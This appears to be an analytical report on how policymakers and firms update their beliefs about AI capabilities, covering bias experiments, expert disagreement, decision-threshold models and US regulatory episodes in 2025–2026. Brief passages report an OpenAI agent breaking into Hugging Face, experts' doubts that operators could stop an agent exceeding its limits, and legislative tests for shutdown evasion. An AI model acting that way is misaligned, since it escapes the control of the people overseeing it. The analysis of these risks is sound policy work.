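People do take some account of intervals. When 308 participants in the main study divided real money between cash payments, school meals and further research, those who had seen wide intervals gave 8 percentage points less of it to cash payments. They apparently disliked uncertain results even though they didn't adjust their beliefs enough.

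Vivalt and Coville simulated the combined effect of both biases. After six studies, a typical participant would expect a gain of 4.5 points, while an unbiased person with the same starting beliefs would expect 4.1. The participant's 95% range would be 2.2 points wide, compared with 3.2 for the unbiased person. The three groups had similar biases, so the policymakers' initial optimism probably came from the evidence they had already seen.

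### How much an uncertain estimate should count

The standard way to combine two independent estimates is inverse-variance weighting. If $s_0$ is the standard deviation of a person's existing belief and $s_1$ that of a new estimate, the new estimate should get a weight of

$$k = \frac{s_0^2}{s_0^2 + s_1^2}$$

and the person should move a fraction $k$ of the way towards it.

Suppose an official expects an AI tool to save a ministry 10% of its staff's time, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A study then finds a saving of 30%. The table shows what the official's new estimate should be if the study is precise (a standard deviation of 2.5 points) or imprecise (10 points), and what it would be if the official ignored the study's precision and averaged the two figures.

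| 95% interval of the study | Correct weight | Correct new estimate | Estimate if the official ignores the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 35% | 0.8 | 26% | 20% |
| 10% to 50% | 0.2 | 14% | 20% |

An official who ignores the interval changes their estimate too little after the precise study and too much after the imprecise one. The second mistake can persist even when better evidence arrives. If both officials see the imprecise study first and a precise study then finds a saving of only 12%, the careful official will settle at 12.5%, while the one who gives every source equal weight will settle at about 17%. Vivalt and Coville worry about this sequence in development aid, where small pilots often report large, uncertain effects that shrink when a government expands the programme.

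Forecasts of AGI have very wide ranges. LEAP's experts gave a median year of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century, and a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, its standard deviation is about 16 years. Suppose an official expects AGI in 2035, with a standard deviation of 5 years, and treats the experts' forecast as one independent estimate. The official should then give that forecast a weight of only 0.09, which moves the official's estimate to 2036. An official who heard only "experts expect AGI in 2050" and averaged the two dates would move to 2042 or 2043.

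But this calculation assumes that the official's confidence is justified, and few officials have good grounds for dating AGI that precisely. With a more realistic standard deviation of 15 years, the official should give the experts a weight of 0.46 and move to 2042. An overconfident official who neglects variance can therefore arrive at about the right estimate, because the two mistakes offset each other.

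The bias towards good news is harder to apply to AI. In the experiment, good news meant that a programme worked better than expected. Evidence that a model is more capable than expected is good news for a minister who hopes for economic growth, but bad news for one who fears cyberattacks. If both ministers give more weight to good news, the same test result will change the first minister's beliefs more.

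Variance neglect may be easier to reduce. People respond better to sample sizes than to intervals, so an adviser could tell a minister, for example, that GPT-5.2's score on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro comes from only 15 problems. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works with AI results.

### Brazilian officials who acted on research

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) found that elected leaders want research and sometimes use it. In the first experiment, 764 Brazilian municipal officials, about half of them mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would improve children's cognitive skills in their own municipality. Each official received 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could spend some of them to learn the result of a real study. On average, they offered 45 tickets, worth roughly $36.

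After learning a result, officials moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it on average, while 28% did not change theirs. Some of these officials may have changed their minds by too little to report, because they could give their estimates only in coarse steps.

Officials gave more weight to larger studies, but not enough. A study in Colombia had 10.9 times as many participants as one in Jamaica. If precision depends only on sample size, its result should have counted 10.9 times as much relative to an official's existing belief, but it counted 1.8 times as much. Hjort and colleagues call this calculation suggestive, because they didn't measure how certain the officials were. Still, it supports the other evidence for variance neglect, and it comes from different people and real research.

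The two teams disagree about whether officials give more weight to good news than to bad news. Hjort and colleagues found no sign of this bias. However, the larger studies they used had also found smaller effects, so bad news often came from the studies that officials trusted more. When the researchers looked only at large studies, their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a bias. Both teams' results support variance neglect, but the bias towards good news remains in doubt.

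A second experiment tested whether research changes policy. Hjort and colleagues invited 881 mayors, chosen at random from 1,818 at a conference, to a 45-minute session on reminder letters, which studies had shown to increase tax payments. About 38% of those invited attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of municipalities in the control group used such letters, and attending the session had raised the chance of using them by 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points, so the true effect could be very small or about twice the estimate. Mayors and their tax officials also had more accurate beliefs about how well the letters work.

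Reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, and a simple recommendation without any research might have worked as well. Few decisions about AI are that easy, and the evidence on AI goes out of date much faster. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 18-fold in 15 months, so a mayor who still relied on a briefing from 15 months earlier would be badly misinformed about AI capabilities.

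### Forecasts and arguments about AI

In a March 2024 survey experiment with 2,440 US adults, political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether the expected date of advanced AI affects what people want from government. Three randomly chosen groups read that, according to experts, AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group got no date. Participants then estimated when jobs would be automated and stated how worried they were and which policies they supported.

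According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the dates given in the forecasts hardly affected people's support for policies such as retraining and a universal basic income, or when they expected job losses to occur. Reading any of the forecasts made people modestly more concerned about unemployment. Of the three dates, only 2060 significantly increased worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable than 2026.

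Menon and Zhang conclude that beliefs about automation are hard to change. But it can be reasonable to give little weight to a short text that cites unnamed experts, and the experiment didn't test how credible participants found it. Later evidence gives some support to those who doubted the 2026 date, since most executives have so far reported no effect on jobs. People may also want retraining whether AI arrives in four years or forty, so unchanged policy preferences don't necessarily show that they ignored the forecast.

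AI specialists were no easier to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 of them to rate nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", before and after a short reading. Some read a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell or a dramatic account of the near future by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. Others read an older essay on dangerous technologies or a magazine article that didn't mention AGI. Their answers shifted slightly towards concern, but not significantly.

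Field suggests that people may be defensive and find it hard to update their beliefs, but the study is too small to show this. Only 87 participants continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. About four-fifths already agreed at the start that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which left little room for agreement to rise. The response rate was about 10%, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer.

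The four studies leave an obvious gap:

| Study | Participants | Subject | Policymakers? | AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivalt and Coville | 400 policymakers, aid agency staff and researchers | School enrolment | Some | No |
| Hjort and colleagues | 764 municipal officials; 1,818 mayors | Early childhood programmes; tax reminders | Yes | No |
| Menon and Zhang | 2,440 US adults | Dates for advanced AI | No | Yes |
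| Field | 111 AI specialists | AI risk | No | Yes |

Surveys of policymakers' beliefs about AI don't measure responses to new evidence, so they don't fill this gap. Variance neglect probably extends to AI, since it appeared among officials, researchers and online workers. It is much less safe to assume that AI forecasts move officials as little as they moved the public, because officials may know more about AI and have more reason to pay attention.

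### Choosing between experts

Officials often have to choose between experts as well as between estimates. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice can reasonably use when two experts disagree and the novice can't judge the subject directly: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, other people's assessments of the two experts' competence, their interests and biases, and their past record.

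One current dispute is about how quickly advanced AI will change society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the models' capabilities will. They favour reforming institutions and making society more resilient over relying mainly on making AI systems safe. They attribute to many AI company chief executives the contrasting view that superintelligence will overcome human and organisational obstacles and produce a century of progress in a few years.

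Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which also transformed society. An official who thinks they consider AI useless would misunderstand the dispute, which is mainly about AI's effects and much less about what models can do.

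An argument helps a novice who can check some of its claims. A legislator can't tell whether AI will soon improve itself without human help, but knows how long a ministry takes to change its procedures. That makes part of Kapoor and colleagues' case unusually easy for officials to judge. This familiarity may also make the case too persuasive, since people tend to trust the part of an argument that matches their experience.

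Goldman thinks a novice can also learn something from seeing which expert answers the other's objections. Laboratory leaders need to explain why most executives report no effect of AI on productivity. Kapoor and colleagues need to explain why a sufficiently capable AI couldn't remove the obstacles itself, for example by running new firms that have no old procedures to change. An official could ask both questions at a hearing. Quick, confident answers would be weak evidence, because chief executives have a lot of practice giving them.

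**Agreement among experts** counts only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose one expert, A, endorses a claim $H$ and then another, B, does too. B's endorsement should multiply the odds that the claim is true by

$$\frac{P(\text{B agrees} \mid \text{A agrees}, H)}{P(\text{B agrees} \mid \text{A agrees}, \text{not } H)}$$

If B always follows A, this ratio is 1, and B's opinion adds no evidence. For example, suppose an official thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and each expert is twice as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one. One endorsement raises the probability to 67%, and a second, independent one raises it to 80%. If the second expert just repeats the first, the probability stays at 67%.

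Many of the 1,000 or more AI company employees who signed the August 2026 open letter see the same internal results and talk to each other, so their signatures amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent opinions. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan worked out their position together, so they shouldn't count as three independent opinions either. LEAP's panel is more varied, but its experts disagree about AI's economic effects, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

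Credentials should count only on the questions they are relevant to. People who run AI laboratories are well placed to know what their models can do, but building a model doesn't teach anyone how quickly hospitals and courts adopt new technology. A degree in computer science doesn't either, which limits how much weight Kapoor and colleagues' technical credentials should get on this question. Expertise can be narrow even within AI. Field found that 63% of the specialists had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation.

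A novice can often discover an expert's interests more easily than judge the quality of the expert's argument. Goldman cites a review of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may choose to study the drugs most likely to work. Leaders of AI laboratories likewise gain financially if investors expect AI to transform the economy quickly. Kapoor and colleagues have a smaller interest, since they set out their position in an announcement of STABL, a new nonprofit that will study the obstacles they consider important. An official has reason to discount both sides' claims, but the companies' claims more heavily.

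Goldman argues that an expert's past record may be a novice's best evidence, because some claims that only experts can judge today will later be easy for anyone to check. His example is a solar eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130. Few people in 2001 could say whether it would happen, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will know. Some predictions about AI also become easy to check, such as whether a system will win an Olympiad gold medal. Others remain hard for non-experts to check. A legislator, for example, can't check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and has to trust the organisations that did.

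Technical progress has been faster than most experts expected, which supports the laboratory leaders' view of capability. The small effects that executives report fit Kapoor and colleagues' view that organisations change slowly, but they would also fit the view that earlier models weren't good enough. An official could therefore reasonably trust the laboratories more about what models can do and Kapoor and colleagues more about how quickly institutions will use them.

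Neither record shows what would happen if AI became capable enough to run organisations itself, the question on which the two sides differ most. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, is pessimistic about whether novices can reliably reach a better-justified judgement when experts conflict. That pessimism seems right for this question, but it is too strong for the rest of the dispute, since an official can learn a good deal from checking who predicted what and who stood to gain.

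## Effects of misjudgement on AI regulation

A mistaken belief about AI makes regulation worse only if it changes which rules officials adopt, and many mistaken beliefs don't. In three US episodes from 2025 and 2026, beliefs about what models could do probably mattered, but lobbying, rivalry with China and turnover among advisers explain at least as much of what politicians did.

### When a belief changes the decision

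Suppose a safeguard costs 1 and prevents a harm of 20, which will occur if a model has some dangerous capability. An official who gives that capability a probability of $p$ should want the safeguard when

$$20p > 1$$

or when $p$ exceeds 5%. An official who goes from 10% to 30% after reading a test report wants the safeguard both before and after. One who goes from 2% to 10% changes sides, although that revision is much smaller in percentage points.

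Mistakes near the threshold also cause only small losses. Suppose an official puts the risk at 2%, and the government therefore goes without a safeguard that costs 1. If the evidence supports 10%, the safeguard would have prevented an expected harm of 2, so the net loss is 1. If the evidence supports 50%, it would have prevented an expected harm of 10, so the net loss is 9.

The probability needed to justify a measure depends on its cost. If the only option were a pause in AI development that cost 4, the probability would have to be above 20%, and the official who went from 10% to 30% would change sides after all. The cost also determines whether overestimation or underestimation can do more harm. With the safeguard that costs 1, overestimation wastes at most 1, while underestimation can lose 19. With a measure that costs 15, overestimation can waste 15, while underestimation can lose only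 5.

Real safeguards work imperfectly and start late. If a safeguard costs $c$, the harm is $H$, a share $r$ of the harm is still to come when the safeguard takes effect, and the safeguard prevents a share $e$ of that remainder, the threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{c}{e\,r\,H}$$

Waiting can bring better evidence. Suppose a year of tests will show whether the capability exists, and a quarter of the harm would occur in that year. Acting now means a loss of 1 in either case. Waiting means no loss if the capability is absent, but if it is present, the loss is 5 from the harm plus 1 from adopting the safeguard a year later. Acting now is therefore better when $6p > 1$, which means a probability above about 17%. If all the harm could occur at once, a safeguard adopted after the tests would come too late to prevent any of it, and the threshold would return to 5%.

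| Situation | Calculation | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard prevents all the harm | 1 / 20 | 5% |
| It prevents half the harm | 1 / (0.5 × 20) | 10% |
| It prevents half, and starts after a third of the harm has occurred | 1 / (0.5 × 0.67 × 20) | 15% |
| A year of tests will settle the matter, and a quarter of the harm falls in that year | 1 / (1 + 0.25 × 20) | 17% |
| The harm is ten times as large because nobody can repair it | 1 / 200 | 0.5% |

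When harm is irreversible, different disagreements about its probability matter. If the threshold for acting is 0.5%, officials who believe the probability is 2% and 10% would make the same decision, while officials who believe it is 0.1% and 1% would not. In their foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Shanahan and Reiner recall the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to estimate the odds that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Probabilities that small are also the hardest to estimate, so the model is least useful when the potential harm is greatest.

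### The costs of expecting too little

Officials who think a capability is far off start work on regulating it too late. They should consider how likely the capability is to exist when a rule takes effect, which may be a year or two after they begin. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow 32-fold in 18 months. If a legislature set a threshold at four times the time horizon of today's best model and took 18 months to bring the rule into force, models would pass the threshold after about seven months. An agency that expected to examine one or two exceptional models would then have to examine most of the industry's models.

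Setting the threshold 32 times higher would not solve the problem, because progress may slow. If horizons double only every seven months, they would grow about sixfold in the same 18 months, and the rule would cover no models when it takes effect.

Testing capacity takes time to build too. In January 2025, on his first day back in office, President Trump revoked a Biden-era requirement for government review of powerful models. According to PPC Land (2026), the voluntary review that Trump set up in June 2026 closely resembles it. The country kept some testing capacity in the 17 months between. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that a federal testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already had voluntary agreements to examine major developers' models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release. Revoking the requirement therefore probably did less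 harm than the 17-month gap suggests.

Tests also achieve little if nobody can act on the results. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that their respondents saw no institutional mechanism for responding to a warning that AI was escaping control. Among the respondents, 26% thought it would be difficult or impossible for operators to detect and stop an AI agent that exceeded its limits, and 48% said it depended entirely on implementation.

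### The costs of expecting too much

The writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio argued in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (March 2025) that governments were making the opposite mistake. He warned of "generality debt", in which people put off hard decisions because they expect AGI to solve the problem later. His example is expanding energy use for AI in the hope that AGI will deal with climate change. If AGI arrives later than expected, the government will have lost years as well as money.

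Regulators also have limited staff. If a regulator with ten specialists assigns eight to a capability that models don't have, only two remain for fraud, faulty hiring software and other present problems. That assignment may still be justified if the possible harm is large enough, but an assessment of the safeguard should include the cases that were neglected to provide it.

Expecting AGI soon can make officials less willing to regulate. Suppose a safeguard slows a country's own developers, which costs it an advantage worth $V$ if the capability is real. An official should then want the safeguard only when

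$$20p > 1 + Vp$$

If $V$ is 10, the threshold doubles to 10%. If $V$ is more than 20, no probability is high enough, and the official opposes the safeguard more strongly the more confident they are that the capability is coming.

*Congress Asks Better Questions* describes a 2025 House hearing on competition with China at which both reactions appeared. Representative Ritchie Torres predicted that the first country to build superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, who also took AGI seriously, was working on a bill to require that AGI be aligned with human values. Another member, who described colleagues as scared, asked whether safety and speed conflicted. Jack Clark of Anthropic answered that so far they didn't, because customers prefer reliable products. If Clark is right, $V$ is small and the case for racing without safeguards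 is weak.

Overestimating AI's danger can also favour large companies. A $5 million review is a minor expense for a company with $10 billion in revenue but ruinous for one with $10 million. Restricting access to a model has a similar effect. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic shared its Mythos model with companies such as Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase so that they could repair their software first. This protected millions of their customers if Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic believed, but otherwise it gave some of the world's richest companies an unjustified head start with a useful tool.

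### After GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people when it came out in August 2025. Within days, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote on social media that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" (Fortune, 2025). He meant predictions that one model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become superintelligent. He wrote that the leading models instead performed about equally well, kept overtaking one another and were developing different strengths (reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, 2025).

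Sacks didn't deny that AI was improving, and he added that the race was dynamic, "so this could change" (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). His evidence concerned the gap between companies, which is a poor measure of how fast they are all improving. In November 2026 the two best models were still roughly tied on Epoch AI's index, although both were far ahead of any model available in 2025.

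Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that AI progress would stay rapid but policymakers would now find preparing for advanced AI less urgent. Progress did stay rapid, but the effect on policy is hard to find. The administration had revoked the Biden-era review seven months before GPT-5 appeared, and Sacks and other advisers had already been pressing Congress to block state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state rules, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026). GPT-5 may have strengthened the administration's confidence in this policy, but it can't have been the original reason for it.

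Officials may also have followed the industry's lead. The journalist Sharon Goldman (2025) noted in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke confidently in January about building AGI but was calling the term unhelpful by August.

### After Claude Mythos Preview

The federal response to Mythos in 2026 is a better example of changed beliefs leading to action. In early 2025, Vice President JD Vance had warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. After a White House briefing in April 2026, he told the heads of the largest AI companies that models like Mythos could expose small-town banks, hospitals and water plants to attacks that local governments couldn't handle. Boak and O'Brien report that even Sacks, who often accuses Anthropic of scaremongering, said the cyber risk was "more on the real side". He reasoned that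 as models get better at programming, they also get better at finding flaws.

Sacks had evidently changed his view of what models could do, but not his view of regulation. By May he was saying that people were treating Mythos like an existential threat, but that it wasn't one as long as everyone used AI to strengthen their defences. The two views would be consistent if he thought safeguards were costly or ineffective.

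The White House prepared an order in May that would have invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before sharing them with other partners. The White House invited executives to a signing ceremony, then called it off. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the reversal to overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, who had by then left his White House post. Trump said he didn't want to obstruct the US lead over China. On June 2 he signed a nearly identical order that cut the maximum period to 30 days. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR.

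The evidence about Mythos hardly changed between the cancelled ceremony and the signing, so beliefs about capability can't easily explain why Trump refused the order and then accepted it. A change in how burdensome the order seemed can explain the reversal, since the delay fell from 90 days to 30.

There are other explanations for why the government acted at all:

- Staff changes gave different people influence. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, as receptive to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's worries about banks. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thought the draft order too weak, according to an official quoted by The Daily Beast.
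- Some of the work may have started earlier. One source told Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) that a related plan, for the Pentagon to lead security tests of AI used by governments, predated Mythos.
- Agencies wanted the model for themselves. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the Treasury and others had asked to join the list of organisations with access, which would let them find flaws in their own systems.

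The response took 118 days, from the announcement of Mythos on April 7 to August 3, when a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the details of the voluntary review were final (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). That is fast for a government, but long enough for time horizons to double at METR's latest rate. OpenAI had previewed a model with hacking abilities similar to those of Mythos by early May, and an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, before the review was ready.

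The summer's incidents gave officials stronger evidence of danger but didn't lead them to adopt binding rules. On September 29, six companies signed a one-page White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start". Trump may have doubted the danger, or he may have accepted it and still thought that mandatory rules would cost too much. In the second case, more evidence of danger would not have changed his decision, just as going from 10% to 30% doesn't change the decision in the model.

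The words the administration uses don't reveal its beliefs either. On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). A federal document that mentions super intelligence may therefore refer to ordinary AI, such as a chatbot that answers questions about tax forms.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

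Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill on September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI released its Astra model, and introduced it with Representative Greg Casar later that month. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department writes safety rules, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison.

Sanders says he believes that companies are losing control of their technology. Common Dreams quotes him saying that their leaders "publicly acknowledge" this, and presents his bill as a response to security failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. He has not had to commit to a date. In an interview for *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), he asked whether people really wanted a system that "could act independently of human control". Someone who thinks the harm would be irreversible can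 support a ban even if they consider that harm very unlikely.

People can support the same ban without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. Among the bill's supporters in the industry, Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said only that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Someone who put the probability of catastrophe at 5% could agree with Cerón Uribe but not with Scholz.

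Other motives could explain the bill too. Sanders was already calling for a pause before the new incidents, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), so they can't fully explain the bill. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, attacks "AI oligarchs", and a politician who distrusts large companies has reason to restrain them whatever their models can do. The bill also has little chance of passing in a Republican Congress, so its sponsors can use it to state a position without weighing its drawbacks as carefully as they would if they expected it to become law.

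Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Most researchers use the word for much more capable systems, and this definition is close to common definitions of AGI. It arguably covers models already on sale, since Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 and the best models can finish technical tasks that take a person about a working week. A defender of the bill could argue that it doesn't cover these models, because they fall short of an employee's standard on Epoch AI's routine work. A court would have to decide which people and tasks to compare them with. A legislator who thought the bill concerned only distant systems could therefore vote to ban current ones by mistake.

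### Were policymakers ahead of the evidence or behind it?

Salvaggio's case that policymakers expected AGI too soon rested on a survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Of those surveyed, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result doesn't directly measure when they expected AGI. A researcher could have expected it by 2028 from a new approach and still have been among the 76%. The survey therefore doesn't support the title of Salvaggio's article, though many of the researchers may well have thought AGI was distant.

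Salvaggio's claim about policymakers was also weak. The main example is a conversation between a journalist and a former Biden adviser in which the definition of AGI kept shifting. The conversation is better evidence of confusion about the term than of policy based on it. Less than a year later, only about 20 members of Congress appeared to take AGI seriously. Some governments invested heavily in AI, but they could have done so for economic growth without expecting AGI.

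Progress since then has weakened the sceptical case on capability. An official who began preparing in March 2025 for AI agents that could hack real companies would have had about 16 months before OpenAI disclosed that one had done so. It is harder to settle whether AGI itself was imminent. OpenAI's president said that Astra might qualify, but no model meets the demanding definition used in LEAP's surveys. At the 2025 House hearing, Clark said that AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a data center" might be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027. AI's results in mathematics this year make that look much less fanciful than it did, but its performance on Epoch's office work was presumably worse than geniuses would have managed.

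Several of Salvaggio's recommendations don't depend on when AGI arrives. He wants policymakers to ask for precise definitions, set specific goals for AI research and hear from people outside the industry, such as labour unions. An official who expects AGI next year has at least as much reason to do these things as one who expects it in 2060. His warning about AI's effects has also held up better than his warning about its capabilities, because most executives still report no change in jobs. A government that had rebuilt its welfare system in 2025 for mass unemployment would so far have acted too early.

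On cybersecurity, critics who say governments are behind have the stronger case. Shanahan and Reiner describe the AI debate as "breathless in industry, ponderous in government", and the months after Mythos fit that description. But governments can be late without underestimating AI. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* points out that Congress has also stalled on privacy and social media, and that attempts to override state AI laws have repeatedly failed. The same gridlock stops bills that would tighten regulation as well as bills that would loosen it, so better forecasts would do little to help Congress act.

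### Rules that depend less on forecasts

A government can tie a rule to the capabilities models demonstrate, so that officials don't have to agree in advance on when those capabilities will arrive. Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), takes this approach. It requires agencies to create a classified set of cyber benchmarks within 60 days and to choose a score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

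The threshold model shows why such a trigger can attract people who disagree. Suppose a test detects a dangerous capability 80% of the time when it is present and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when it is absent. Four officials with different beliefs update them by Bayes' rule, and each wants the safeguard when the probability exceeds 5%:

| Belief before the test | If the test finds the capability | If it doesn't | When the official wants the safeguard |
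|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 0.1% | Never |
| 2% | 14% | 0.5% | Only after a positive test |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% | Only after a positive test |
| 30% | 77% | 8.7% | Always |

A test allows the officials at 2% and 10%, who would otherwise vote on opposite sides, to support the same rule. The officials at the extremes won't be satisfied unless the test becomes more accurate, which is a good argument for funding better tests before a dispute over a particular model begins.

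Setting a trigger still requires a short forecast, because an official who sets it at the dangerous level leaves no time to put safeguards in place. If a safeguard takes six months to put in place and ability doubles every 3.6 months, models will become about three times as capable in the meantime, so the trigger should be set at about a third of the dangerous level. If ability doubles every seven months, it can be set at a little over half. Being wrong about the next six months is less serious than being wrong about the next ten years.

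The June order has other gaps. Its benchmarks cover only hacking, the danger that had just frightened officials, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking wouldn't meet the threshold. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out a licensing requirement. Keeping the benchmarks secret makes it harder for developers to train models to pass them, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the threshold makes sense. Access begins at most 30 days before a model goes to other partners, which may be too late to prevent an accident during a company's own tests.

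Sanders and Casar's bill includes more specific triggers alongside its broad ban. The new department would monitor models at every stage for abilities such as evading shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and would supervise their removal. Testers can look for these abilities in a controlled setting, but the bill's other criterion, the ability to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, is much harder to test safely.

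Some measures need hardly any forecast of AI capabilities. Repairing a software flaw, for example, is worthwhile whether a person or a model would have exploited it. The June order sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find such flaws and coordinate repairs. It also asks agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools.

A government also loses less from a misjudgement if it can easily withdraw its rules. In the earlier example with a year of tests, acting immediately made sense only at a probability above 17%. If the government could recover half the safeguard's cost by repealing it when the tests found nothing, the threshold would fall to about 9%. Repeal must be a real prospect, which may require an expiry date in the law, since agencies rarely give up powers voluntarily.

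Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that it may be more urgent to decide which actions should be off limits "regardless of the odds" than to agree on an acceptable level of risk. A ban on letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons is the clearest candidate. Officials who think AI is too unreliable for the job and those who think it may become too powerful to control can both vote for it.

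## Effects of misjudgement on the use of AI in firms and agencies

Many executives and commanders decide which work to give to AI, and a wrong belief about its capability can lead them to make two kinds of mistake. **Over-adoption** is giving AI work that it does worse than the people or tools it replaces. **Under-adoption** is withholding work that it would do better or more cheaply. An organisation can make both mistakes at once, for example by letting a chatbot handle angry customers while its accountants still copy figures by hand.

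### Why both mistakes can last

Managers mostly see results from the option they chose. Suppose a firm's staff get 70% of cases right, and a manager tries an AI tool on five cases and keeps it only if it gets at least four right. A tool that is right 80% of the time will fail this test 26% of the time. The manager then goes back to relying on staff and never learns that the tool was better.

A tool that is right 60% of the time will pass the test 34% of the time. Adopting such a tool is a mistake that is easier to discover, because the tool keeps making errors. But the manager also needs to know how well the staff did the same work, and may no longer be able to find out once they have left.

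Human projection, the assumption that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI, can also lead firms to use AI for too much or too little of their work. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, a firm that makes this assumption never settles on using AI for only some of its work, even when that is best. In their experiment, AI did better than people on hard mathematics problems and worse on easy ones. A firm that gave AI only the hard problems would see it do much better than people, conclude that it was more able in general, and give it the easy problems too. If the firm started with the easy problems instead, it would see AI do worse than people and never try it on the hard ones.

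In a version of the model where AI improves over time, the firm adopts AI too late and then uses it for too much. The model is too strict to describe real people accurately, since more than half of the participants in the experiment eventually divided the work correctly. But they had first seen 60 results, which is more than many executives see before they decide.

### Jobs cut in advance

Many firms have cut staff because of what they expect AI to do. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries and published the results in early 2026. According to HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*, 60% of organisations had made such cuts. The survey report describes them as thirty times as common as cuts that followed actual use of AI.

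That ratio is probably too high. It seems to come from dividing 60% by 2%. *Expected AI gains prompt hiring freezes before returns are proven* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that 2% of organisations had made *large* cuts after putting AI to use. The 60% seems to include cuts of any size. Bacudo also describes the 60% differently, as organisations that had reduced or frozen hiring, which is much milder than dismissing people.

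The organisations in the sample also seem unusually keen on AI, since 90% reported at least moderate value from it. By contrast, about nine in ten executives in the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on jobs. The 60% figure therefore can't describe firms in general.

McKinsey's surveys give a lower estimate of how far expectations exceed results. Last year, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's total employment within a year. Tinkoff and colleagues report that only about half that share now say it did. The share expecting a decline in the coming year has nonetheless risen to 39%.

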